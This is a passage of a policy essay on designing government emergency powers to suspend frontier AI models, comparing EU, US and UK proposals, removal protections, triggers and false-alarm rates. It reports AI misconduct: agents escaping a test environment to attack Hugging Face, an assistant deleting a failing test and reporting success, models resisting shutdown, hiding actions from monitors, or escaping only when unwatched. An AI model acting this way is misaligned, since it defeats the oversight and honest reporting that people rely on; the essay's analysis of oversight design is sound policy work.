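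A court can also hold the power and use it when an agency asks. The Securities and Exchange Commission already asks judges to freeze a suspected fraudster's money before it disappears, and Anthropic has drafted an AI law that relies on courts. A judge is hard to intimidate, but in an emergency may hear only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret court that approves US intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications. It made the government change others, and officials may have held back their weakest requests. Even so, a judge is a weaker check when hearing only one side.

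The last candidate is an international body. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it can only publish assessments. The closest model with more power is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council. Its board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its obligations, but the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can each veto the Council's decisions. An international inspectorate could help verify a treaty, but it is poorly suited to an emergency that lasts only a few days.

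The ratings below are rough judgments, and assume that each body has enough money and staff.

| Holder | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Hours | Low without advisers | Low | High if voters are paying attention |
| Executive agency | Hours to days | High | Low to moderate | Through its minister |
| Independent commission | Days to weeks | High | High where members are hard to dismiss | Moderate |
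| Court, at an agency's request | Hours to days | Low; relies on the evidence it receives | High | Written reasons and appeals |
| Multi-member board | Days, if prepared | Varies | Depends on who can dismiss members | Members can blame each other |
| International body | Months or years | High | Low towards the most powerful states | Weak |

### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already holds a power of this kind over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on these models through its AI Office. The main powers are in three articles, which have been enforceable since 2 August 2026.

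Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer is obeying the law. If that isn't enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a risk that could affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office must consult the AI Board first. It can then demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

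Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that the tests revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An outside panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a formal alert. The AI Office can also try to settle the matter by talking to the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but must then hear the developer's response as soon as possible.

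The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawing a model from the market, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The EU's courts would probably block a careless recall as disproportionate, but the most drastic measure shouldn't have the loosest condition. The Act also generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would struggle to stop a training run.

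The Commission is more independent than a national minister. Its members may not take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the same institution investigates, decides and imposes the fine. The Commission also wants to build up Europe's own AI industry, which could make it stricter with an American model, and it negotiates trade with the United States, which could make it more lenient.

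### The proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act goes further than the EU's law because it covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the emergency power would work.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. On a preliminary finding, the Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this.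 A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding.

Every order would have to include the reasons for it and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could ask for a quick administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of each order. A developer that broke an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and breaking one wilfully would be a crime.

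The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This partly addresses the worry that officials who can't meet a new law's limits will use an older law. It would stop a president from citing an AI catastrophe to invoke another emergency statute, but officials could probably still send an export-control letter about a jailbreak if they gave a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk.

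The weak point is that the Secretary of Commerce, who would sign an emergency order, would also appoint the official who is the main source of evidence for it. That official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive incident reports and license the private verifiers. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the appointment would not need Senate confirmation, although the Senate confirms all the other under secretaries of commerce. The essay traces this to an earlier draft of the bill, in which a lower-ranking director had most of the same duties. The bill also provides no money for the office.

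Other proposals would expand the Commerce Department's role or create a new department. Senators have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In November, three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs presents it as bipartisan safety legislation in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Because the act is only an outline, its sponsors can still change, at little political risk, who would hold any emergency authority.

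Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. His bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, usually understood as AI far more capable than any human (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A dedicated department could hire experts and wouldn't have to balance safety against export sales. But the president can dismiss any Cabinet secretary, and a department that exists to police one industry has a reason to keep finding dangers in it. The department would also have to decide which models count as superintelligent, which would give it a great deal of power over a few companies.

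### Keeping the jobs apart

An emergency order involves three tasks: investigating the danger, declaring an emergency and carrying out the order. If one official does all three, that official can act without having to convince anyone else that the evidence is sound.

The people who investigate a possible emergency should not be able to declare it alone. Investigators become attached to their suspicions, and they may have collected only the evidence that supports them. Since 1946, US law has barred agency staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it in formal hearings. But the rule exempts agency heads, who are the most likely to sign a shutdown order, so an AI law would need its own rule to cover them.

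Whoever declares the emergency should not carry out the order alone. With most AI models these roles are already separate, because the developer controls the model. The developer's staff can read the order, ask a court to suspend it, and tell the public. An official who could switch a model off remotely would bypass these checks, so some engineers propose hardware switches that need several parties to agree.

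Nobody involved should gain from the result. Michael's risk memo on Anthropic clearly broke this rule, since he was negotiating the contract that the designation put pressure on. Institutions can have the same conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe, until Congress split it up in 1974 because critics thought it was putting promotion ahead of safety. The Commerce Department has a similar problem, because part of its job is to help American companies sell abroad. A defence ministry has a worse conflict, because it buys AI models and may want one with fewer restrictions.

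If investigating and declaring an emergency are separate jobs, the official who declares it will know less than the investigators, and explaining the evidence will take time. One remedy is to let that official follow serious investigations from the start, so that a request for a signature doesn't come as a surprise.

### When one key-holder can dismiss the other

Many safeguards require two officials to agree before the government can act. Suppose a law requires both the Commerce Secretary and the head of an AI safety agency to sign an order, and a president wants to use such an order to punish a company. The Secretary signs, but the agency head reads the evidence and refuses. The president dismisses the agency head that afternoon and appoints an acting replacement, who provides the second signature that evening. More often, the president would not need to dismiss anyone, because an agency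 head who expected to be dismissed would sign or quietly resign.

Something like this happened on 20 October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The third in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening. Public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. A president can therefore suffer politically for removing people who refuse, but in an AI case the company might already have lost its customers.

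A second signature may still be worth requiring even if the president can force some abusive orders through. In the earlier cost example, it saved $0.45 billion by cutting the chance of abuse from 40 to 25 per cent, and its delay cost $0.1 billion. If the president can force through half of the abusive orders that the second official would have blocked, the chance of abuse falls only to 32.5 per cent and the saving drops to about $0.23 billion. The second signature stops being worthwhile if the president can force through more than about 78 per cent of those orders.

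#### Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years, Congress tried to prevent such dismissals by protecting the members of independent commissions. The law let a president remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without relying on any of these grounds, and she sued.

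On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone exercising it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed for-cause removal protections. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court also defined executive power broadly, writing that an agency that enforces a law against private parties is using it, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

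Ordering a company to stop an AI model clearly fits that description, so if an AI commission has that power, Congress probably can't protect its members from dismissal. A respectable argument for this result is that voters can punish a president for a reckless shutdown but can't remove a commissioner who has five years left to serve. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the decision upset more than a century of practice and would cause chaos. The decision also left unclear whether a president can directly remove lower officials whom a department head appointed. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act may be one of them.

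On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, keeping the protections for its governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency could hardly claim a long tradition. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the *Cook* ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case before dismissing her. Roberts's other example of an office without executive power was the ordinary federal courts, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

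This also changes how well existing safeguards work. Regulators needed three approvals to protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, and only the Federal Reserve's now comes from people the president can't dismiss at will.

#### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service suggests several substitutes, including Senate confirmation, a quorum requirement (a minimum number of members who must be present) and a supermajority vote. A quorum requirement makes it harder for a president to dismiss most of a commission and rule through those who remain. But it also lets a president stop the commission from acting by dismissing enough members. After Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of the year. Losing its quorum would prevent an AI commission from ordering any shutdown, whether abusive or necessary.

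A supermajority rule can require at least one vote from the party out of power, if the law reserves seats for it. A president can dismiss that party's members and leave their seats empty, which defeats a rule requiring "four fifths of the members present" but not one requiring "four votes" on a five-member commission. The president could try to fill the empty seats with sympathetic members of the other party, but would need the Senate's help if the law required confirmation.

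Congress could also require the Secretary to get a judge's approval before using emergency powers. No president can dismiss a federal judge, so after *Slaughter* this is the most secure option in the United States. In the fastest-moving emergencies, the law might let the Secretary act alone for a day or two while the judge considers the request. Countries whose constitutions allow independent regulators have more options.

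A regulator's formal independence can be misleading. In January 2025 British ministers pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the country's competition regulator, because they wanted more emphasis on economic growth. They replaced him temporarily with Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. The regulator had recently gained new powers over large technology companies.

### Supervisors inside companies

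Continuous supervision gives a regulator its own evidence. In 2014, for example, the US Federal Reserve had permanent teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. They read daily and weekly reports, met managers and could ask for almost any document. Nuclear regulators go further and keep resident inspectors at power plants.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes examiners of this kind inside AI companies. Government laboratories and security agencies would first agree on hazard levels and the safeguards for each, based on the categories used for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. The examiners would then check that companies follow the safeguards. According to the framework, the Pentagon already puts staff in its contractors' factories, while outside researchers usually see AI models only after something has gone wrong.

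An AI supervisor would want safety-test results, records of what models have done, and the reasoning the models write out while working. It could do most of this work without basing staff at the company, and British bank supervisors mostly work this way. Tests that need direct access to a model's weights are better done on site, because a second copy of the weights in a government office would be another target for thieves.

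Continuous supervision suits AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a model may become dangerous months before its release. It also limits some kinds of abuse. If a minister claims that a model has suddenly become a threat, the supervisory team's earlier reports show whether anyone was worried before the company criticised the government. But a team with full access could also help a hostile minister search for a pretext, so it shouldn't report only to that minister.

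#### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would give much of this work to independent verification organisations. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would each have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that smaller developers would need only an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety rules. A company could pass that audit even if its rules were very weak.

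A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. Because the verifier would work outside the government, it would be harder for a minister to invent a threat. But the Secretary could also act without a referral, so the verifier's agreement wouldn't be required.

Verifiers could face pressure from both the company and the government. The company hires them, as was the case with the credit-rating agencies that gave top marks to bad mortgage bonds before 2008. The Under Secretary licenses them and could threaten their business. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's audit office would report on this every year. Verifiers would also have a good reason to report problems, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned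 out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

Other grounds for revocation are easier to misuse. One is that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete, which an official could claim about almost any AI verifier. Expert panels would advise on licences, but the summary doesn't give them a veto. It would help if the company couldn't choose its own verifier and the Under Secretary couldn't revoke a licence during an emergency investigation.

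### Capture by companies and politicians

A regulator can be captured without anyone taking a bribe. AI agencies need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the developers, have worked for them or hope to. Supervisors who spend years with a company's staff may also start to see problems as the company does. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Beim's team found that examiners had deferred too much to the banks. One interviewee said that capture began within weeks of an examiner's arrival.

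To guard against capture, bank and nuclear regulators move supervisors to another company every few years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and compare how several companies handle the same problem. These measures are harder to copy in AI. There are only about five companies at the frontier, so a few rotations would take a supervisor through all of them. A long ban on industry jobs would put off many good applicants, though higher salaries would help.

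Oversight bodies' dependence on companies for evidence is harder to fix. OpenAI proposed in June that a federal centre should test frontier models before release, using methods developed with the companies. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this lets companies help design the tests they will be judged by. The centre couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. Companies could then benefit as much from a slow or underfunded centre as from a lenient one. Khan suggests that because there are so few companies, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. It would first need the staff, the methods and access to the models.

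Companies can also influence which models a law covers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. This protects small developers from mandate creep. But as training becomes more efficient, models of the same ability will fall below the computing threshold, and companies just above it will have a strong reason to ask for an increase. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while milder ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. This may be a sign of capture, or legislators may have sensibly started with rules they knew companies could follow.

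Politicians capture regulators through appointments, budgets and threats of dismissal. Defences against capture by politicians can make capture by companies easier, and vice versa. A regulator funded by company fees is harder for a legislature to weaken through budget cuts but easier for the companies to influence, while one that depends entirely on a minister has the opposite problem. A fee set by law, which neither the companies nor the minister can cut, avoids some of both problems. So does sending the same evidence to several institutions, since a company or a politician would then have to win over all of them.

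### If the executive branch fails

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that too many AI laws assume a competent and honest executive. It borrows the idea of graceful degradation from engineering. A well-designed aircraft can still land after losing an engine, and a good AI law should keep working when the executive branch is hostile or incompetent. President Joe Biden's order on AI relied entirely on the next president wanting to keep it, and Trump cancelled it in his first week back in office.

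One of the essay's examples is the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee punished for reporting a danger would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal court. Officials could still delay the complaint or reject it hastily, but they couldn't keep it out of court indefinitely by failing to decide. The FRONTIER Act offers a confidential channel for reporting incidents but doesn't protect the employees who use it.

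The other example is expertise outside the executive branch. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff studied technical questions for members of both parties. The essay proposes reviving it and giving state attorneys general technical help. A revived office would fit the law after *Slaughter*, because the Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. It couldn't order a shutdown, but it could tell Congress if the evidence for one was weak.

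Establishing an institution by statute protects it only partly. The Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board was created under an executive order, and in January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. A statute would have made the board harder to abolish but might not have prevented the dismissals.

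An executive with the power to order a shutdown can fail by doing nothing as well as by doing too much. A Commerce Secretary friendly with a developer could ignore a verifier's warning, because the FRONTIER Act's summary mentions no duty to respond. The bill also bars the rest of the federal government from acting on the same grounds. Congress could fix this with a version of the whistleblower rule that has a much shorter deadline. If the Secretary hadn't answered within 48 hours, the verifier could take its evidence to a judge.

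That would give private organisations a way to start a shutdown, and a verifier might misuse it against a client's competitor. Asterisk's essay accepts that spreading authority has drawbacks, including slower action by a government with good intentions. Here the risk seems acceptable, because the verifier would have to convince a judge and could lose its licence over a false warning. A Secretary who disagreed would have to explain why in court.

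## Defining the emergency

A judge reviewing a shutdown order, or a second official who has to sign it, must compare the evidence with the trigger. If almost any evidence meets the trigger, neither has grounds to refuse. If no evidence can meet it in time, the official holding the power will miss a real emergency or use an older law instead. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) responded to the June order against Anthropic by calling for regulation that gives companies and officials "a more stable equilibrium". Whether regulation can do that depends heavily on how it words the definition of an emergency.

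### Harm done and harm threatened

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Homeland Security Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An AI system can cause one in four ways:

- It sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
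- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill text dated 13 July doesn't mention catastrophic harm, although Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* and The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* both described a power over systems "deemed capable" of it. The text mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in describing the controls that companies might have to keep ready.

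Requiring past harm makes a pretext harder to invent, because deaths and losses leave evidence that outsiders can check. But it also delays action. Suppose testers find that a popular model will explain, step by step, how to make a dangerous virus. The Secretary can't issue an order because no covered incident has occurred: nobody has died, and the model has neither hidden anything nor resisted its operator.

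The same wording can also allow an order after the danger has passed. If a developer fixes a fault in March, the Secretary could still use the incident to justify an order in May, because the trigger doesn't require a continuing danger. The order must be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy", which should help a court reject the worst of these orders.

Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a draft bill that would let a court stop a model's release or use. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the court could act only on an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its creator's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade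 a federal judge in Washington, and no other department could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, an idea Democrats have resisted.

What counts as an emergency depends heavily on the meaning of "imminent". The FRONTIER Act covers any catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", so the catastrophe itself can be years away. A model that has a small chance of contributing to a disaster in 2031 arguably poses a present risk. An official could use that reading against almost any frontier model.

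Requiring the harm itself to be close could stop officials from acting while they can still prevent it. If a developer plans to publish the weights of a dangerous model on Friday, the harm may be a year away, but a shutdown order will be nearly useless once the weights are public. A better trigger would be that the last good chance to prevent the harm will pass before ordinary procedures can finish. The official would then have to explain both why the model is dangerous and why a hearing next week would be too late.

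Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* in the UK Parliament as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a computer network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". The minister could therefore act before a disaster, but only after an intrusion or malfunction. This is a sensible structure for cyberattacks, but it doesn't cover a model that gives out instructions for making a biological virus, because no network has been compromised.

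### Numbers and judgment

Officials can count ten deaths after they happen, but a threat of more than 50 deaths is a forecast, and two honest experts might disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. A numerical threshold is still useful for threats, because it is much easier to show later that an official's written estimate was badly wrong than to show that the official was wrong about "a serious danger".

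The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are becoming standard. They appear in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, in the FRONTIER Act, and in the Great American AI Act, another draft in Congress. The Great American AI Act would make large developers explain whether their models could pose a risk of that size, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 uses the figures to define what developers must plan for and report. A threshold that suits a reporting duty may not suit a shutdown order, because a needless shutdown does far more harm than a needless report.

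The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold for economic damage is low. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, mostly the firm's own money. If a frontier model made the same mistake today, the Secretary could order its developer to shut it down for every customer. But a $1 billion threshold may be too high, because the extortion scheme that Colgan and colleagues imagined could do a great deal of damage before anyone could show a threat of that size.

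The bill sets no minimum harm for its other kinds of incident. Suppose a programmer tells an AI assistant to fix a program that fails a test, and the assistant deletes the test and reports success. It has arguably pursued a goal that its operator did not intend, and if it hid the deletion from monitoring software, it has also concealed an action. AI systems do things like this fairly often. Because the bill is much stricter about damage than about misbehaviour, an official looking for a pretext would choose misbehaviour. Congress could fix this by requiring that the misbehaviour create a real danger of serious harm.

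### The five wordings compared

Two other proposals are at an earlier stage. In November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarised recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". The next day, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and Jacobs described an authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Representative Don Beyer, another sponsor of the Act, said they were still seeking advice on the text. Neither phrase is a finished legal definition, and it would be unfair to criticise either as one, but comparing them with finished wording shows what the drafters still have to decide.

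| Proposal | What must be true | Measurable threshold | Who decides, and how sure they must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred: resistance to shutdown, unintended harm, concealment or loss of control | 10 deaths or $100 million for unintended harm; none for the rest | Homeland Security Secretary "determines"; no stated standard of proof |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or severely injured | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
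| California's recommendations | "An emergency" | None in the governor's summary | The state; no standard in the summary |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "A serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs's words | None in that phrase | Neither stated in the sponsors' announcement |
| UK amendment | An AI-related network compromise that poses a "catastrophic risk" | None; it covers "large-scale" disruption or harm to life, and "significant degradation" of national security | Secretary of State, with "reasonable grounds to believe" |

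### Two events from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

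The other event is the reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable model that prompted the Commerce Department's June letter. The News International reported that the department lifted its restrictions on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access the next day. The department and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, so the results below depend partly on whose account one accepts.

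| Proposal | Would the attack on Hugging Face qualify? | Would the Fable jailbreak qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably, as loss of control, unless the exclusion for testing applies | Probably not, because a weakness is not yet an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably not; it was the right kind of danger, but apparently too small | Only with evidence that an attack of the required size was close |
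| California's recommendations | Unclear, although the governor cited similar escapes as a reason for the plan | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Probably, while the attack continued | Yes on the government's account, no on Anthropic's |
| UK amendment | Probably not; the damage seems too limited | No, unless someone had already used it to compromise a network |

The numerical threshold in Anthropic's draft probably excludes the July attack because the attack did limited damage. But the damage is a poor measure of the danger, because an AI system that can break into another company once may do so again, and might reach a hospital next time. The vague wording of the SAFE AI Act is better suited to this case, but it would also have made the June order against Anthropic easy to justify.

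A precise trigger could cover this kind of near miss. It might apply when an AI system has broken into computers without the owner's consent and the developer can't show that it has regained control of the system. Hugging Face's own records would have been good evidence of the break-in. A jailbreak that nobody had used against a real target would not qualify, so officials would need a separate trigger for dangerous weaknesses, with its own evidence requirements.

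#### The exclusion for structured testing

The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and developers need to do it without fearing a shutdown order. If a model's bad behaviour in a test could justify such an order, the most thorough testers would give the government the most grounds for one, and some companies would test less.

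The sponsors introduced the bill in response to an incident that began in a test, so the exclusion might cover the case they cited, although they may not have noticed. The draft is dated 13 July, and The Next Web placed the break-in in the same week as the bill's introduction on 23 July.

OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were taking part in an evaluation the whole time, and were even trying to learn how it was scored. The definition of loss of control covers a system that pursues an unintended goal "outside of" structured testing, and these agents arguably pursued their goal during a test. The government's lawyers could reply that anything the agents did outside the test environment was not part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test.

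The government has the better argument, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, so a court could disagree. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers whose owner has not agreed to the test. Congress would also have to check who the bill covers, because it applies to companies that offer the AI system to others and earn at least $500 million from it, which might leave out a model that a company is still testing internally.

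A narrower exclusion would not remove every bad incentive. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers can reduce the number of escapes they have to report under the FRONTIER Act by training models either not to try to escape or to try only when nobody is watching. Both would look like progress from outside, so an official who counts reported incidents could be reassured by a model that has become more dangerous.

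### Why most alarms are false

Even a well-worded trigger depends on tests that are sometimes wrong. Suppose an oversight body receives 1,000 alarms about AI models, of which 5 are real. Its test catches 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. On average, it would flag about 24 alarms, of which only four or five would be real.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
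| Real danger | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| No real danger | 19.9 | 975.1 | 995 |
| Total | 24.4 | 975.6 | 1,000 |

When the test flags an alarm, the alarm is real only about 18 per cent of the time (4.5 ÷ 24.4). The test catches nearly all real alarms and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of harmless ones, but harmless alarms are so much more common that most of the flagged ones are harmless.

Officials still shouldn't ignore the test. Under the earlier formula, an 18 per cent chance easily justifies a shutdown that would prevent fifty times as much harm as a needless one would cause. If the shutdown would prevent only three times as much, the threshold is 25 per cent, and officials should look for more evidence first.

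A second test on the flagged alarms can provide more evidence. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, about 4.05 real alarms and 0.4 false ones will be flagged by both tests, so about 91 per cent of the alarms flagged twice will be real. But the two tests together miss 0.95 of the 5 real dangers, almost twice as many as the first test alone, and the second test takes time. The improvement is also much smaller if both tests rely on the same faulty logs.

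A trigger that excludes weak alarms also helps. If requiring an actual break-in raised the share of alarms that were real dangers from 5 in 1,000 to 50 in 1,000, the original test would be right about 70 per cent of the time. Public fear can lower that share. After last summer's incidents, half of American adults wanted AI development to pause, according to a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite. If worried people submitted 3,000 alarms and only 6 were real, the same test would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

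False alarms also help a dishonest holder. If the 20 or so false flags fell evenly on five frontier developers, each would have about four. An official who wanted to punish one developer could wait for its next flag, act on it, and ignore similar flags against the others, all without inventing any evidence. A good trigger should therefore require the holder to explain how it treated other models with the same test result.

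### How sure the holder must be

American civil courts usually decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. If a judge applied this standard to the danger itself, 18 per cent would not be enough, and the judge would refuse action in all 24 flagged cases, including the real ones. A looser standard, such as "reasonable grounds to believe", would allow action in the real cases but also in most of the false ones.

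The UK amendment is looser still because it combines two uncertain judgments. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, which the amendment defines as a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to serious harm. If courts treated each standard as a one-in-three chance, the minister could act when the chance of harm was about one in nine. That threshold might be right for a catastrophe, but Parliament should choose it deliberately.

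A better definition would separate facts from forecasts. The holder should have to show that the basic facts are more likely true than not, for example that the jailbreak works or that the model has broken into someone else's network. The holder could then act on a much lower probability of disaster, as long as the expected harm justifies it. This would let officials respond to a small chance of very large harm without letting them invent the facts.

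Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. A lower standard makes sense in the first hours, when evidence is incomplete. But "preliminary" describes when the Secretary decides and gives little idea of how strong the evidence must be.

#### Who must supply the evidence

If the developer has to prove that its model is safe, the government will nearly always win, because nobody can prove that a model will never do something dangerous. If the government has to prove the danger without the developer's help, it will often lose, because the developer has most of the test results and logs. The law could make the government prove its case but require the developer to hand over records within hours. If the developer refused, the judge could assume that the records would have supported the government's case.

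The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is too slow for an emergency. Anthropic's draft relies on evaluators from a Commerce Department registry. AI companies could pay the evaluators but could not make the payment depend on the result, and an evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department. That is better than relying on the company's own report, but three days is a long time to wait when a threat is imminent. The evaluator should have to call the department immediately and send the full report later.

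Anthropic would be subject to the law and had already lost two products to a government order, so it has an obvious interest in making the government's task hard. Its spokesperson called the policies "sensible". The requirement to convince a judge is a good safeguard whoever proposed it, but Congress should look more carefully at the high threshold for harm.

### How Britain froze a bank's assets under an anti-terrorism law

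In October 2008 Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three largest banks, collapsed. About 300,000 people in Britain together held more than £4 billion in its Icesave online accounts. Iceland had promised to protect deposits in Iceland, and British ministers feared that money would leave the London branch before British savers got anything back.

On 8 October the Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which Parliament had passed after the attacks of 11 September. Officials made the order at 10 a.m. and it took effect ten minutes later. Parliament received it at noon.

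Nobody accused the bank of terrorism, and the Act did not require any link to terrorism. The Treasury needed only a reasonable belief that a foreign government or resident had taken, or was likely to take, action "to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy (or part of it)". A bank that might not repay its British savers easily met that description, as would a Japanese carmaker planning to close a factory in Sunderland.

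The evidence was less clear than the government suggested. The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, said on the radio that morning that Iceland had told him it did not intend to honour its obligations. But in the published transcript of their call the day before, Iceland's finance minister, Árni Mathiesen, referred Darling to an earlier letter in which Iceland had promised to support the fund that insured the deposits. Darling had good reason to doubt that Iceland could find the money, but being unable to pay is different from refusing to. The Act did not require anyone outside the Treasury to compare the two accounts before the order took effect.

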